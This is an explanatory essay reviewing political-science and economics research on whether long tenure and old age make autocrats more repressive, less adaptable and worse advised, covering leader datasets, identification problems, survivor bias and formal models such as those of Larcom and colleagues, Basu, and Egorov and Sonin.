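# Evidence on how long tenure and old age change rulers' conduct

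## What exactly is claimed, and why is it hard to test?

The effect of long rule on rulers is a subject of research in political science, economics and psychology. Researchers compare presidents, monarchs and dictators early and late in their time in power, and young rulers with old ones, to find out whether the way they govern changes. Four claims come up again and again:

1. Long-serving or old rulers repress more. They jail, censor and kill more of the people they govern.
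2. They change policy less, and hold on to programmes that have stopped working.
3. They decide more erratically, with sudden reversals and gambles.
4. They hear less honest advice, because the people around them learn to keep bad news to themselves.

A ruler could fit some of these claims and not others, or could leave the economy alone for twenty years and then invade a neighbour on a whim. Claims about arrests are also easier to check than claims about ministers withholding warnings, because researchers can count arrests but not warnings that were never given.

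People often make these claims without separating time in office from old age. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, argues that the ageing of the world's dictators brings lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Tenure and age would call for different remedies. If long tenure causes the harm, a term limit would help, but it wouldn't stop someone from first taking office at 78. If old age causes it, an age limit of 70 would help, but it would let someone who seized power at 30 rule for forty years.

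### The terms and the data

Tenure is a ruler's unbroken time in office, so a ruler who loses power and returns starts again at zero. An autocrat, whom many authors call a dictator, is a ruler whom voters cannot remove through free and fair elections. Repression is a government's use or threat of force, imprisonment or censorship against people under its rule.

Personalism is the degree to which power rests with the ruler personally rather than with a party, an army or some other institution. It is easy to confuse with the harshness of a regime. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) contrasts the Soviet Union after Stalin, which was fully autocratic yet fairly institutionalized, with Turkey under Erdoğan, which combines some features of democracy with highly concentrated rule. Personalism is also hard to measure. The paper compares six measures of it and finds that,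 among autocracies, the correlation between any two ranges from 0.12 to 0.46. For eight rival codings of which countries are autocracies, the range is 0.73 to 0.92. The six measures broadly agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist but disagree about China under Mao.

Whether a study of tenure should hold personalism constant depends on whether long tenure produced the personalism or resulted from it. Suppose a ruler spends ten years stripping the party and the army of their power, and then represses more because nobody can object. Tenure has then increased repression by increasing personalism, and a researcher who holds personalism constant will miss part of tenure's effect. Suppose instead that the ruler had all that power on the first day and lasted because of it. A researcher who doesn't hold personalism constant will then attribute its effects to tenure. Both cases probably describe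 some real rulers.

Most statistical work on rulers starts from a list of who ruled when. The best-known list, *Archigos*, is presented in *Introducing Archigos* by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza and covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It records each country's effective leader, the person who actually exercised power, whatever their title. Rafael Trujillo, for example, counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic even between August 1938 and May 1942, when he did not formally hold the presidency. Without this rule, a ruler's recorded tenure would restart if he handed the presidency to an ally and later took it back. For each leader, the list gives the dates and manner of entry and exit, dates of birth and death, gender, earlier spells in office, and whether the person suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving. A later edition has 3,409 entries with a birth year, start date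 and end date, enough to calculate age and tenure, according to the *Archigos* documentation in peacesciencer, a software package for conflict research.

The list also shows that long rule is rare. The median leader in the original data lasted 729 days, or about two years. The mean is a little over four years because a few leaders stayed for decades, but only five percent lasted more than 16 years. Findings about very long tenure therefore come from a small share of rulers.

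*Introducing the LEAD Data Set* (Ellis, Horowitz and Stam, 2015) describes a companion dataset on more than 2,000 leaders over the same period. LEAD stands for Leader Experience and Attribute Descriptions, and most of it concerns life before office: military service, childhood, education, family and occupation. *Why Leaders Fight*, by the same three scholars, puts the number of attributes at more than twenty. The variables in peacesciencer's *LEAD* documentation include years of earlier political experience and whether the leader had physical or mental health problems. This information helps researchers see how rulers differed before power could have changed them. A newer collection, Political Leaders through Time, has a version that covers the period since 1789. Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) explain in its *Codebook* how they flag birth and entry years they consider highly uncertain.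 Researchers have to use other data, on arrests, growth or wars, to study rulers' conduct in office.

### Age, tenure and the calendar

Even with birth dates and entry dates for thousands of rulers, it is hard to work out how much of any change comes from age and how much from tenure, because both go up by one with every year a ruler stays in office.

A ruler born in 1940 who took power in 1980 would be 50 in 1990, with ten years in office, and 60 in 2000, with twenty. If he held 100 more political prisoners in 2000 than in 1990, the cause might be ten more years in office, ten more years of age, or something that happened to the whole world in the 1990s. Studying this one ruler more closely would never separate the three explanations.

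The usual way to deal with worldwide trends is a method called fixed effects, which removes whatever is constant for a ruler or common to a year. In practice the researcher gives every ruler a constant and every calendar year a constant, and then looks for a pattern in what is left:

repression = ruler constant + year constant + b × tenure + c × age

Here b is the effect of one more year in office and c the effect of one more year of life. But tenure is the calendar year minus the entry year, and age is the calendar year minus the birth year. Substituting these gives

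b × tenure + c × age = (b + c) × year − b × entry year − c × birth year

A ruler's entry year and birth year never change, so the ruler constant can absorb them. The term (b + c) × year is the same for every ruler in a given year, so the year constant can absorb it. Any pair of values for b and c then fits the data equally well, so neither can be estimated. Including the year constant means comparing each ruler with the others in office at the time, who have also become a year older and served a year longer. Subtracting the change they share therefore also subtracts the effect of that extra year of age and tenure.

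Researchers can partly get around this problem, but each method has a drawback. A researcher who drops the year constants can estimate the sum b + c, provided that there is no worldwide trend. That assumption is especially risky for age. Nyrup reports that the average dictator was about 55 in 1950 and is about 65 now, so a comparison of young and old dictators is partly a comparison of the mid-twentieth century with the present. A researcher who drops the ruler constants instead can estimate b and c separately, because some sixty-year-olds are in their second year in office and others in their twentieth. But these are different people, and they may have differed all along. Rulers who lose office and return offer a little information about tenure, since their tenure resets while their age does not, but there are few of them.

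Nonlinear effects can also be estimated with both sets of constants in place. If repression rises steeply in the first five years and then levels off, we can detect the levelling off but not the overall slope. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011) work in this setting, with constants for country, year and dictator in a sample from 116 countries. They argue that economic growth falls as a dictator's expected remaining time shrinks. The risk of death climbs much faster at 75 than at 50, so a measure of mortality risk could pick up such an effect in their setting, whereas age in years alone could not.

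### Who is left after ten years

From the start, rulers who last long differ from those who fall early. The resulting distortion, called survivor selection, can look like a strong effect of tenure even when no ruler has changed.

Imagine 100 new rulers. Fifty are harsh and each hold 100 political prisoners every year they rule. The other fifty are mild and each hold 20. Each year, a harsh ruler has a 5% chance of losing office and a mild one has a 15% chance.

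| Years in office | Harsh rulers left | Mild rulers left | Harsh share | Average prisoners per ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 60 |
| 5 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 71 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 80 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 92 |

If the last column is plotted against the first, rulers take about two more prisoners for each of their first ten years in power. This rise occurs because the mild rulers left sooner, not because any ruler changed his behaviour. If harsh rulers had been more likely to fall early, the same plot would suggest that power makes people gentler.

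Ruler constants solve this version of the problem because they compare each ruler only with himself, and no ruler in the example changes over time. They do not help when a ruler's chance of survival shifts along with his behaviour. If rulers who soften in their eighth year tend to be gone by their ninth, the records of long tenures will include hardly anyone who stayed soft for long.

### Repression as a cause of long tenure

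Long-serving rulers may repress because they have been in power for a long time, or they may still be in power because they repress. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021), in *Tenure through Tyranny*, studied the second possibility using data on 246 spells in office (more than 11,000 leader-months) in 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006.

The starting point is a simple model in which a ruler faces two threats, a coup and a revolution. The army dislikes disorder, so the risk of a coup falls as repression R rises, in proportion to α/R, where α reflects how much repression the army wants. Ordinary citizens dislike brutality, so the risk of revolution rises with repression, in proportion to βR², where β is their sensitivity to it. The total risk is lowest at R* = (α/2β)^(1/3). Moving below that level raises the risk of a coup by more than it lowers the risk of revolution,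 and moving above it does the reverse.

To test this, they needed to know when a government had repressed more or less than people would expect. They first predicted the monthly number of repressive acts in each country from recent protests, riots and anti-government violence, along with wealth, population, institutions and the country's own past. They call the gap between the actual and predicted numbers unexpected repression. Then they estimated how the gap in one month relates to the leader's removal in the next, using a method that treats coups, revolutions and all other exits as competing ways for a tenure to end.

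Both predictions held up. The risk of a coup by the fortieth month in office was nearly 4% when repression was about 0.8 acts a month below the expected level, and almost zero when it was the same amount above. Revolutions showed the reverse pattern, with a risk of roughly 1.5% when repression was unexpectedly heavy and almost none when it was light. However, repression can only fall far below the expected level when that level is high, which happens in months of serious unrest, so the unrest, rather than the weak response, could be causing the coups. The reported results are very similar after also controlling for the expected level, which partly answers this objection.

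Still, they describe their evidence as correlational and their measure of the interaction between protest and repression as crude. Coups and revolutions are also rare, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the results. By their account, earlier studies disagreed, with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith finding in 2010 that physical repression had no significant effect on survival, and Abel Escribà-Folch finding in 2013 that it helped in some circumstances.

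Taken at face value, the figures imply that too little force is somewhat more dangerous to a ruler than too much. The rulers who survive would then tend to be more repressive, and researchers studying tenure would wrongly attribute this to long rule. The distortion looks modest because the risks are so small. Still, rulers have strong reasons to take them seriously. Goemans and colleagues found that only about a fifth of leaders whom domestic opponents forced out irregularly avoided exile, prison or death in the following year.

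A ruler's age can mislead in a similar way, because opponents also take it into account. *Alternation through Death* (2018), an analysis of 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, links older dictators to a lower likelihood of violent rebellion and finds no such link in democracies. The proposed reason is that opponents lose less by waiting for an old dictator to die than by fighting him. An ageing autocrat may therefore repress less simply because fewer people rebel, which would hide any tendency of old age to make him harsher.

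### What the research designs can and cannot fix

No single method deals with all of this, so researchers combine several.

Fixed effects are the most common method. Depending on which ones the researcher includes, they remove lasting differences between countries or between rulers, and shocks that hit everyone in a given year. They do not rule out reverse causation. Blattman and colleagues, for example, compare the incomes of personalist and other regimes using fixed effects for country and year. They also control for the previous four years of income, because regimes often change hands during slumps. Their estimates are causal only if, after these controls, nothing else that affects income is related to the type of regime, and they urge caution about such claims.

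A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, typically in a close election. A candidate with 50.1% of the vote is much like one with 49.9%, so it is close to chance which of them gets the office, and later differences are probably due to holding it. This deals with both survivor selection and reverse causation. If researchers follow the two candidates, the design also separates the effect of office from that of age, since both candidates grow older at the same rate. That advantage disappears if researchers compare the places the two would have governed, because a newcomer who beats an incumbent is often younger as well as new. The design also needs honestly counted votes. It can help estimate the effect of an extra term for a mayor or a president, but it provides very little evidence about the thirtieth year of a dictatorship.

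For autocrats, the nearest substitute is an unexpected death. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash does not depend on a recession or a protest, so a researcher can compare the country before and after without worrying that such events explain the change in ruler. Economists have used these deaths to test whether individual leaders affect growth. Isolating the effect of tenure is harder, because the successor is not only new to the job but also a different person, and usually younger. The cleanest comparison would be between deaths in the third year of rule and deaths in the thirtieth, among rulers of about the same age, but there have been few such cases.

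## Do rulers become more repressive the longer they stay?

Economists have built two models of how a ruler who starts well can become a tyrant without any change in his character. In both, he turns to repression because he fears what will happen to him if he loses office, and the more wrong he has done, the more he has to fear. The models differ on when repression rises and whether it can fall again, and neither neatly fits the evidence on real dictators.

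### How grievances build up

Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2016), in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, describe a dictator who answers to no voters but whom his people may try to overthrow. Every year he has funds z, which might come from oil or foreign aid. He can take rents c, meaning money for himself, or pay for repression r, so that c + r ≤ z. Both leave people with grievances. The three economists call the total his stock of wrongdoings, S, and it changes from one year to the next as follows:

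S(t+1) = δS(t) + r + χc

Here δ is the share of grievances that people still hold against him a year later. The number χ converts rents into units of repression, so if χ is 0.5, people mind a unit of rents half as much as a unit of repression.

While S stays below a threshold S*, nobody tries to remove him. Once S passes S*, an opposition forms, and Larcom and colleagues assume that it never disbands. From then on he has a chance p(r) of losing power each year, which he can lower through repression. If he loses power, he suffers a punishment Ψ(S) that grows with his stock. They call S* the Mogadishu line, a term for the point at which foreign peacekeepers switch from keeping the peace to fighting.

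Suppose, purely for illustration, that δ = 0.9, χ = 0.5, S* = 12 and z = 4, and that two rulers start with clean records. One takes rents of 2 a year. The other takes 3 a year until people organise against him, then switches to rents of 2 and repression of 2.

| Year | Stock with rents of 2 | Stock with rents of 3, then repression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
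| 16 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 18.3 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 25.9 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 28.6 |

The more modest thief adds 1 to his stock each year, while people forget a tenth of the existing stock. His stock levels off at 10, where the two amounts are equal, so he never meets opposition. The greedier thief adds 1.5 a year. His stock would level off at 15, but it crosses the threshold in year 16. After that he adds 3 a year (2 for repression and 1 for rents), and his stock climbs towards 30.

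His repression stays at zero for fifteen years, then rises to 2 in year 16. An observer might conclude that power had slowly corrupted him, although he wants the same things as he did in year 1.

### Why he doesn't stop

Suppose that two units of repression cut the ruler's chance of losing office in a given year from 30% to 5%, and that his punishment if he loses office equals his stock of wrongdoings. In year 16, that stock is 12.2, so repression lowers his expected punishment by about 3.1 (25% of 12.2). This is more than the two units of rents he gives up to repress, so he represses.

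If the threshold had been 6 instead of 12, the opposition would have appeared in year 5, when his stock was 6.1. The same repression would have spared him only 1.5, less than he would have given up to carry it out. He would have done better to steal less. With rents of 1 and no repression, his stock would have drifted down towards 5, and the punishment he risked would have shrunk with it. This calculation covers only the next year. The dictator in the full model also weighs all the later years, but the logic is the same.

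Once an opposition exists, Larcom and colleagues find two steady states, or levels at which the ruler's stock of wrongdoing stops changing. In one, he has done little wrong and represses lightly because he has little to fear. In the other, he has done a great deal of wrong and represses heavily to avoid punishment. The same ruler could end up in either state, depending on when his people turn against him. If they do so before his stock reaches a critical level between the two, which is 8 in the simplified example, he will improve. If they do so later, he will get worse.

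### Why he takes the first risk

The ruler crosses the threshold because he doesn't know it is 12. If he knew, he could take almost 2.4 a year forever without needing to repress anyone.

In the model, the ruler first assumes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. As his stock rises and nothing happens, he rules out the values he has already passed. He therefore grows more confident that he can reach a given higher level safely, until the year he crosses the threshold. If the maximum is 20, he starts with a 25% chance of reaching 15 safely. That chance rises to 50% once he has safely reached 10, and to 62% at 11.9.

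The ruler knows that each step is riskier than the last, since going from 0 to 1 carries a 5% chance of crossing the threshold and going from 10 to 11 carries a 10% chance. So he increases his rents more slowly than a ruler who feared no revolution. But he may still end up in the heavily repressive steady state and regret it. Larcom and colleagues stress that this happens only if the ruler doesn't know the threshold and his past wrongs make repression more attractive. If he knew the threshold, he would stay below it, and if his past wrongs didn't have this effect, he could cross it and then recover.

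When the ruler has less money (a lower z), the critical stock is higher, and below some level of funds the heavily repressive steady state disappears because the ruler can't afford it. Foreign aid to Zimbabwe rose from $26 million in 1979 to $849 million in 1984 (in 2011 dollars), partly as a reward for Mugabe's good behaviour, and the model implies that this money made him more likely to become repressive. Larcom and colleagues cite studies in which windfalls of aid or oil led to more political violence, but note that researchers have not reached a consensus about natural resources.

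### Mugabe, Rawlings and others who changed

The model's two main cases are Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Jerry Rawlings of Ghana. Mugabe took office in 1980 promising reconciliation between black and white citizens. During his first decade, literacy rose from 45% to 80%, and foreign governments gave him many honours. By the late 2000s he was ruling through fear, and the economy was ruined. Rawlings became less repressive. He seized power in December 1981, and his rule began with killings, arrests and torture. He soon faced unrest at home and pressure from abroad, and by the early 1990s he had allowed elections. He stepped down after two elected terms, and his main rival took over peacefully.

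Larcom and colleagues attribute the difference to when each ruler met opposition. Rawlings met resistance soon after he started repressing people, while Mugabe got away with his first wrongs. The gravest of these was Gukurahundi, the killing in the 1980s of supporters of his rival Joshua Nkomo. Mugabe's former spokesman Jonathan Moyo later said that it hung over Mugabe and partly explained his need to stay in office until he died. Mugabe's rule became harsher once a serious opposition party, the Movement for Democratic Change, began to threaten him.

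However, the Gukurahundi killings make Mugabe a poor example of a ruler who became more repressive with time. They took place in his first decade in power, so a researcher who counted political killings might well find that he was at his worst early on. Larcom and colleagues acknowledge that his start was not flawless, but say his behaviour clearly deteriorated.

Larcom, Sarr and Willems list other rulers who changed in one direction or the other. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they also described Ferdinand Marcos, who was a popular president of the Philippines before he imposed martial law. The table uses their dates and includes one event marking each change where they give one.

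| Ruler | In power from | Change | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula (Rome) | AD 37 | Harsher | about 2 |
| Kwame Nkrumah (Ghana) | 1952 | Harsher: imprisonment without trial, 1958 | 6 |
| Ferdinand Marcos (Philippines) | 1965 | Harsher: martial law, 1972 | 7 |
| Bashar al-Assad (Syria) | 2000 | Harsher by 2005 | 5 or fewer |
| Chun Doo-hwan (South Korea) | 1979 | Milder: end of martial law, 1981 | 2 |
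| Jerry Rawlings (Ghana) | 1981 | Milder: elections, early 1990s | about 10 |
| Daniel arap Moi (Kenya) | 1978 | Milder from 1992 | 14 |
| Kenneth Kaunda (Zambia) | 1964 | Milder: legal opposition parties, 1990 | 26 |

In this list, the rulers who got worse did so within seven years of taking power, and the changes that came latest in a ruler's tenure were all improvements. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because the economists picked these rulers to illustrate a theory, and rulers who never changed don't appear. But the list does show that some dictators improve.

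Outside events can also change how a ruler behaves during a long tenure. Rawlings, Moi and Kaunda all became less repressive around the end of the Cold War. Moi faced protests in July 1990, but he also lost American support once the Soviet Union had collapsed and Kenya mattered less to Washington. Aid to Kenya fell from $2 billion in 1989 to $442 million in 1999. Larcom and colleagues see the cut as a reason why his rule became milder, which fits their argument about funds but is unrelated to how long he had been president.

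### A ruler who looks only one step ahead

The second model comes from Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank. In 2013 he met Daniel Ortega, the president of Nicaragua, whom he had admired since his student days for overthrowing the dictator Anastasio Somoza. Ortega then became a tyrant himself, and Basu wanted to know whether this was part of a general pattern. *The morphing of dictators* (Basu 2023) argues that it is, and that the cause is a common failure to think far enough ahead.

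He compares staying in power to putting off an errand. The economist George Akerlof once had to post a parcel from India for his colleague Joseph Stiglitz. Every morning, queuing at the post office seemed more trouble than it was worth, so he left it for the next day, and the delay grew far longer than he would have chosen in advance. A dictator who always wants just one more term can likewise stay far longer than he would have chosen at the start.

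The Wire, an Indian news site, republished the paper with its algebra. Time comes in terms of, say, four years. In each term the ruler chooses a number e between 0 and 1, which stands for how much evil he does to stay in power. To keep things simple, e is also his probability of getting another term. A term in office is worth x to him and a term out of office is worth y, which is less than x. Doing evil costs him remorse, r(e), which grows more and more steeply as e rises. (In this model r stands for remorse, not repression.) He picks the e that maximises

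xe + y(1 − e) − r(e)

which is the point where r′(e) = x − y. So the bigger the gap between life in office and life outside it, the more evil he does.

The evil a ruler does in one term makes leaving office less attractive in the next, because it gives prosecutors and enemies more to pursue. He therefore does more evil to stay in power, which makes leaving even less attractive.

For example, if x = 10, y = 6 and r(e) = 12e², the ruler chooses e = 4/24, or about 0.17, in his first term. If this choice cuts the value of leaving from 6 to 1, he will choose e = 9/24, or about 0.38, if he gets a second term. Over three terms he can then expect a total of about 21.8, compared with 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 if he had done no wrong and left after one term. He is slightly worse off by his own standards, and his country is presumably much worse off.

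Basu's theorem has two parts. The first is that a ruler who considers only the current term and the next one will do more evil every term. The second is that, for some values of x, y and the other quantities, a ruler who planned all his terms together would do none. The first part follows from the widening gap. The proof of the second is weaker, because for three terms it compares a ruler who does no evil only with the short-sighted one and leaves out every choice in between. Short-sightedness does make the ruler behave worse, but in the example above a far-sighted ruler would still choose an e of about 0.06 in his first term, because a very small wrong improves his chances and does him almost no harm later. Doing no wrong can be the best choice if punishment also falls on rulers who lose office immediately, a variant that Basu mentions in a footnote.

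The size of the bias is also debatable. Basu says a small amount is enough, but the ruler in his algebra completely ignores how his evil acts will affect his later exit. Basu does argue that a ruler who looked a few terms ahead, but not to the end, could still fall into the trap.

### Where the two models disagree

The dictator in Larcom and colleagues' model plans carefully but doesn't know how much his people will tolerate, so he may go for decades without repressing anyone and then change suddenly when an opposition forms. His conduct may also improve. Basu's dictator has no such uncertainty but fails to plan ahead, and his conduct gets worse every term, whether or not anyone protests.

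The models also differ on whether people forgive. In Larcom and colleagues' model, old grievances fade at a rate set by δ, so a ruler who behaves better has less to fear each year. Basu's model leaves out this fading. His algebra shows a gradual slide, although the summary of his work in Oxford University Press' *Dictators* describes a threshold of bad behaviour after which no good deeds can undo the damage. Such a threshold is much closer to what Larcom and colleagues describe.

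Both models depend on the ruler's fear of what comes after power. That fear is reasonable, but even violent rulers sometimes leave. Idi Amin of Uganda, Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia and Marcos all did so after being offered asylum or amnesty. A ruler's supporters may also fear what happens to them if he leaves. After Mugabe lost an election in 2008, he was reportedly ready to step down, but his generals talked him out of it because they feared prosecution at the International Criminal Court. Neither model includes supporters with crimes of their own. Larcom and colleagues do mention a related idea from Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, that a ruler who kills his predecessor has to expect the same from his successor.

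Alternatively, tenure may have no effect of its own. In Davenport and colleagues' model, the safest level of repression depends only on how the army and the citizens feel about force. A ruler in his twentieth year should then repress exactly as much as one in his second, unless those feelings have changed.

### How rulers gather personal power

Researchers can observe a ruler taking control of his party and army, though not how much he fears punishment. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* traces this process for 466 dictators between 1950 and 2010.

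They used an index by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which combines eight yes-or-no questions into a score from 0 to 1. Four questions concern the government and the ruling party:

- Does the ruler give out high office according to personal loyalty?
- Has he created a new party to support him?
- Does he choose the party's executive committee?
- Is that committee absent, or does it merely approve his decisions?

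The other four concern the security forces:

- Does he personally control the security apparatus?
- Does he promote loyal officers, or force out officers from other groups?
- Has he set up a paramilitary force or guard that answers to him?
- Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

On average, the score rises quickly in a ruler's first years and more slowly after about twenty years in office. The most common first move in civilian politics was to hand out posts according to loyalty. This was how 166 dictators began, 83% of them in their first year. In the army, 139 dictators began by promoting loyal officers, 84% of them in their first year.

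How much the score grows after that depends on how the ruler began. Rulers who began by appointing loyalists to civilian posts already averaged 0.38 in their first three years, against 0.51 over their whole time in office. Those who began by promoting loyalists in the army averaged only 0.14 in the first three years and 0.34 overall, so most of their increase came later.

Many rulers went little further than their first step. Of the 287 who began with one of the six most common first moves in the army, 196 never made a separate second move there. Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay kept going, but slowly. He made appointments based on loyalty in his third year and gained full control of his party only in his thirteenth.

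Purges of officers are the part of the index closest to repression, since they involve prison or death without a fair trial. They become more common as tenure lengthens, as do new paramilitary forces. This appears to be the best sign in the data that long-serving rulers become more violent, at least towards their own officers. The timing of purges also seems to matter for how long a dictator stays in power. Seven dictators began with a purge and nothing else, and they lasted 3.7 years on average. Another 29 purged as a second step, about six years after their first, and lasted 16 years.

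But survivor selection badly distorts these averages. The median dictator lasted five years, and most of the 93 who made none of the eight moves left sooner. Excluding Leonid Brezhnev (18 years) and Sangoulé Lamizana of Burkina Faso (14 years), they stayed an average of only 2.7 years. Their departure alone would raise the average score. The 29 who purged second had to survive long enough to make a second move, so we can't conclude that waiting kept them in office.

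### Power grabs after failed coups

A steady average can also hide sudden jumps, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point to failed coups as one cause. A ruler's allies can normally restrain him by threatening to remove him. When some of them try and fail, he learns that he is in danger, and the threat from the others is less credible for a while. This gives him both a reason and a good opportunity to take more power.

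Libya followed this pattern. Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 as head of a council of twelve officers. After some of them backed a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to a handful of members, and in 1977 he abolished it. In Sierra Leone, Joseph Momoh came to power in 1985 and took personal control of the security apparatus in 1987, after uncovering a plot against him.

These jumps look more like the first model than the second, because they follow an act of opposition rather than the start of another term. However, the threat comes from inside the regime, while Larcom and colleagues had popular opposition in mind. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, the military and government elites have removed most dictators, and mass uprisings occur in fewer than 4% of the years that countries spend under autocratic rule. Nearly 60% of autocratic regimes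 have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign. If the threshold S* refers to mass protest, most of these regimes never reached it, and the model gives no reason to expect their rulers to become more repressive with time.

### From personal power to repression

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, find that concentrating power in one ruler leads to more repression and less respect for human rights. They measure personalism by degrees instead of sorting regimes into personalist ones and the rest.

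One could infer from the two findings that rulers become more repressive over time, because they gather personal power and personal power leads to repression. If so, most of the increase should come early, when personalism grows fastest, and rulers who stop after one power grab should show little further change.

This is only an inference, and each step could be wrong. Something else may cause both the power grab and the repression. A ruler who has just survived a coup attempt has reason to jail his opponents whether or not he also takes over the army, so researchers who compare the years before and after could wrongly conclude that the takeover caused the arrests. Power gathered gradually over fifteen years also may not have the same effect as power a ruler held from his first month. Frantz and colleagues' finding is about how much power a ruler has, and it treats a newcomer with a high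 score the same as a veteran with one.

Repression may even fall during a long reign, because a dictator who has frightened or exiled his opponents may have few people left to arrest. Counts of arrests and killings would then go down while people remained just as afraid. A new ruler often still has rivals to defeat, and people haven't yet learned what he will do to them. Chun's government killed several hundred protesters in Gwangju in 1980, within a year of his coup, and he later relied on riot police instead of soldiers. That was a real improvement for protesters, but we can't tell from it whether he had changed or whether the massacre had scared people out of protesting.

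A direct test would follow each ruler from year to year and compare how much he repressed with how much unrest he faced, perhaps using Davenport and colleagues' measure of unexpected repression. It would look for sudden changes in repression after failed coups and new protest movements, then check whether years in office still made a difference after accounting for those events. In quiet times, repression should still climb from term to term if Basu is right, but show no trend if Larcom and colleagues are right.

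The data so far suggest that rulers gain personal power quickly at first, and that those who last gain it more slowly afterwards. They don't establish that repression rises steadily with tenure. In the historical cases, some rulers became more repressive over time and others less. Several of these changes followed a protest, an attempted coup or a loss of foreign money, any of which can happen early or late in a ruler's tenure.

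## Do advisers stop telling long-serving rulers the truth?

In the models of Basu and of Larcom and colleagues, a ruler represses because he fears what will happen if he loses power. The same fear can also worsen the advice he gets. A minister who understands the country well can tell when the ruler is about to fall and change sides at the right moment. A frightened ruler may therefore prefer a less perceptive minister, who is less useful in a crisis but also less dangerous. Political scientists call this the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

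Even competent and loyal officials may hide bad news. A ruler may blame a provincial governor who reports a failing harvest, and if every neighbouring governor has claimed a record crop, the honest figure will look like his own failure. If he claims a record crop too, the ruler may not discover the shortage until the governor has moved to another post. The governor will tell the truth only if he expects a worse punishment for a lie discovered later than for bad news today. A more powerful ruler can punish both more harshly, so the governor's honesty depends on which of the two the ruler actually punishes.

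Rulers may also hear the truth and ignore it. Psychologists have found in experiments that people who hold power take less advice. So when a ruler makes a terrible decision, his advisers may not have known better, may have known and kept quiet, or may have told him and been ignored.

### Why a better adviser is easier to bribe

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theory of "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. The model has a ruler, an adviser and an opponent who wants the ruler's job. As in the paper, the ruler is "she" and the adviser is "he".

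In any period the ruler is vulnerable with probability q and otherwise secure, but she doesn't know which. She can choose a risky policy, or give up an amount C to choose a safe one. She loses power only if she is vulnerable and chooses the risky policy.

The ruler appoints an adviser to find out whether she is vulnerable. His competence, θ, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and it ranges from 1/2 (chance) to 1. He then either reports what he has seen or lies. If he reports truthfully and she survives, she pays him a wage w. If he lies and she survives, she imposes a punishment of severity π. If he lies and she falls, her opponent gives him a reward R. He knows the size of R, but she doesn't.

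An adviser who thinks she is secure has nothing to gain by lying. One who has seen danger has to consider that he might be mistaken, in which case she will survive his lie and punish him. The probability that the danger is real is

P = qθ / (qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ))

Lying brings him PR − (1 − P)π on average, and telling the truth brings him w. So he lies if R is greater than

R*(θ) = w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

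The second term shrinks as θ rises and disappears when θ = 1, so a more competent adviser will betray the ruler for a smaller reward. He accepts less because he is surer that she will fall if he lies, and so fears punishment less, not because he is less honest than other advisers.

The ruler takes this into account when she appoints him. Let p(θ) be her chance of losing a power struggle and r(θ) the chance that she pays for the safe policy. If winning is worth U to her and losing is worth V, she picks the θ that maximises

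(1 − p(θ))U + p(θ)V − r(θ)C

Egorov and Sonin prove in a model that the more a ruler has to lose, the less competent an adviser she chooses.

For example, suppose that q = 0.2, w = 1, π = 4 and C = 1, and that R follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. Suppose also that she has only two candidates, an expert who is right 95% of the time and a mediocre adviser who is right 75% of the time.

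| | Expert | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he lies when he sees danger | 36% | 2% |
| Chance that she loses power if challenged | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Chance that she pays for safety she didn't need | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Her expected loss if U − V = 6 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Her expected loss if U − V = 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The ruler is better off with the expert if losing power would lower her payoff by 6, but with the mediocre adviser if it would lower her payoff by 10. This is true even though the mediocre adviser leads her to the wrong policy about 25% of the time, compared with about 10% for the expert.

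Most of the worse adviser's extra mistakes are false alarms, and the ruler is less likely to fall with this adviser than with the better one. This holds throughout the model, because a ruler with more to lose accepts worse advice only in return for a lower risk of falling. Egorov and Sonin write that rulers with less at stake choose better advisers and so have a high chance of surviving the next struggle, but by their formulas such rulers run a bigger risk in each struggle than rulers with more at stake.

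Egorov and Sonin's model predicts that rulers will waste money guarding against imaginary threats, which is different from launching a reckless invasion. They argue that poor advisers will also misjudge matters that don't directly threaten the ruler's survival, such as foreign wars. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

### How killing a rival raises the stakes

In the model, repression means executing the loser of a power struggle, and the winner decides whether to do so after each struggle. If she spares him and survives to the next period, she is certain to face a challenge then, either from him or, if he has died, from a new opponent. If she executes him, a new challenger appears in the next period only with probability μ.

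But the execution also gives her a permanent reputation. A ruler who has killed one rival has nothing more to lose by killing the next, so she always does it. Anyone who later defeats her knows that she would kill again if she came back, and so will execute her unless she is likely to die soon anyway. Once she has executed a rival, she therefore expects to die if she loses power, so she picks a less competent adviser.

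The theory is named after this loop. Repression makes a ruler safer for now but worsens the consequences of losing power later, so she chooses loyalty over competence.

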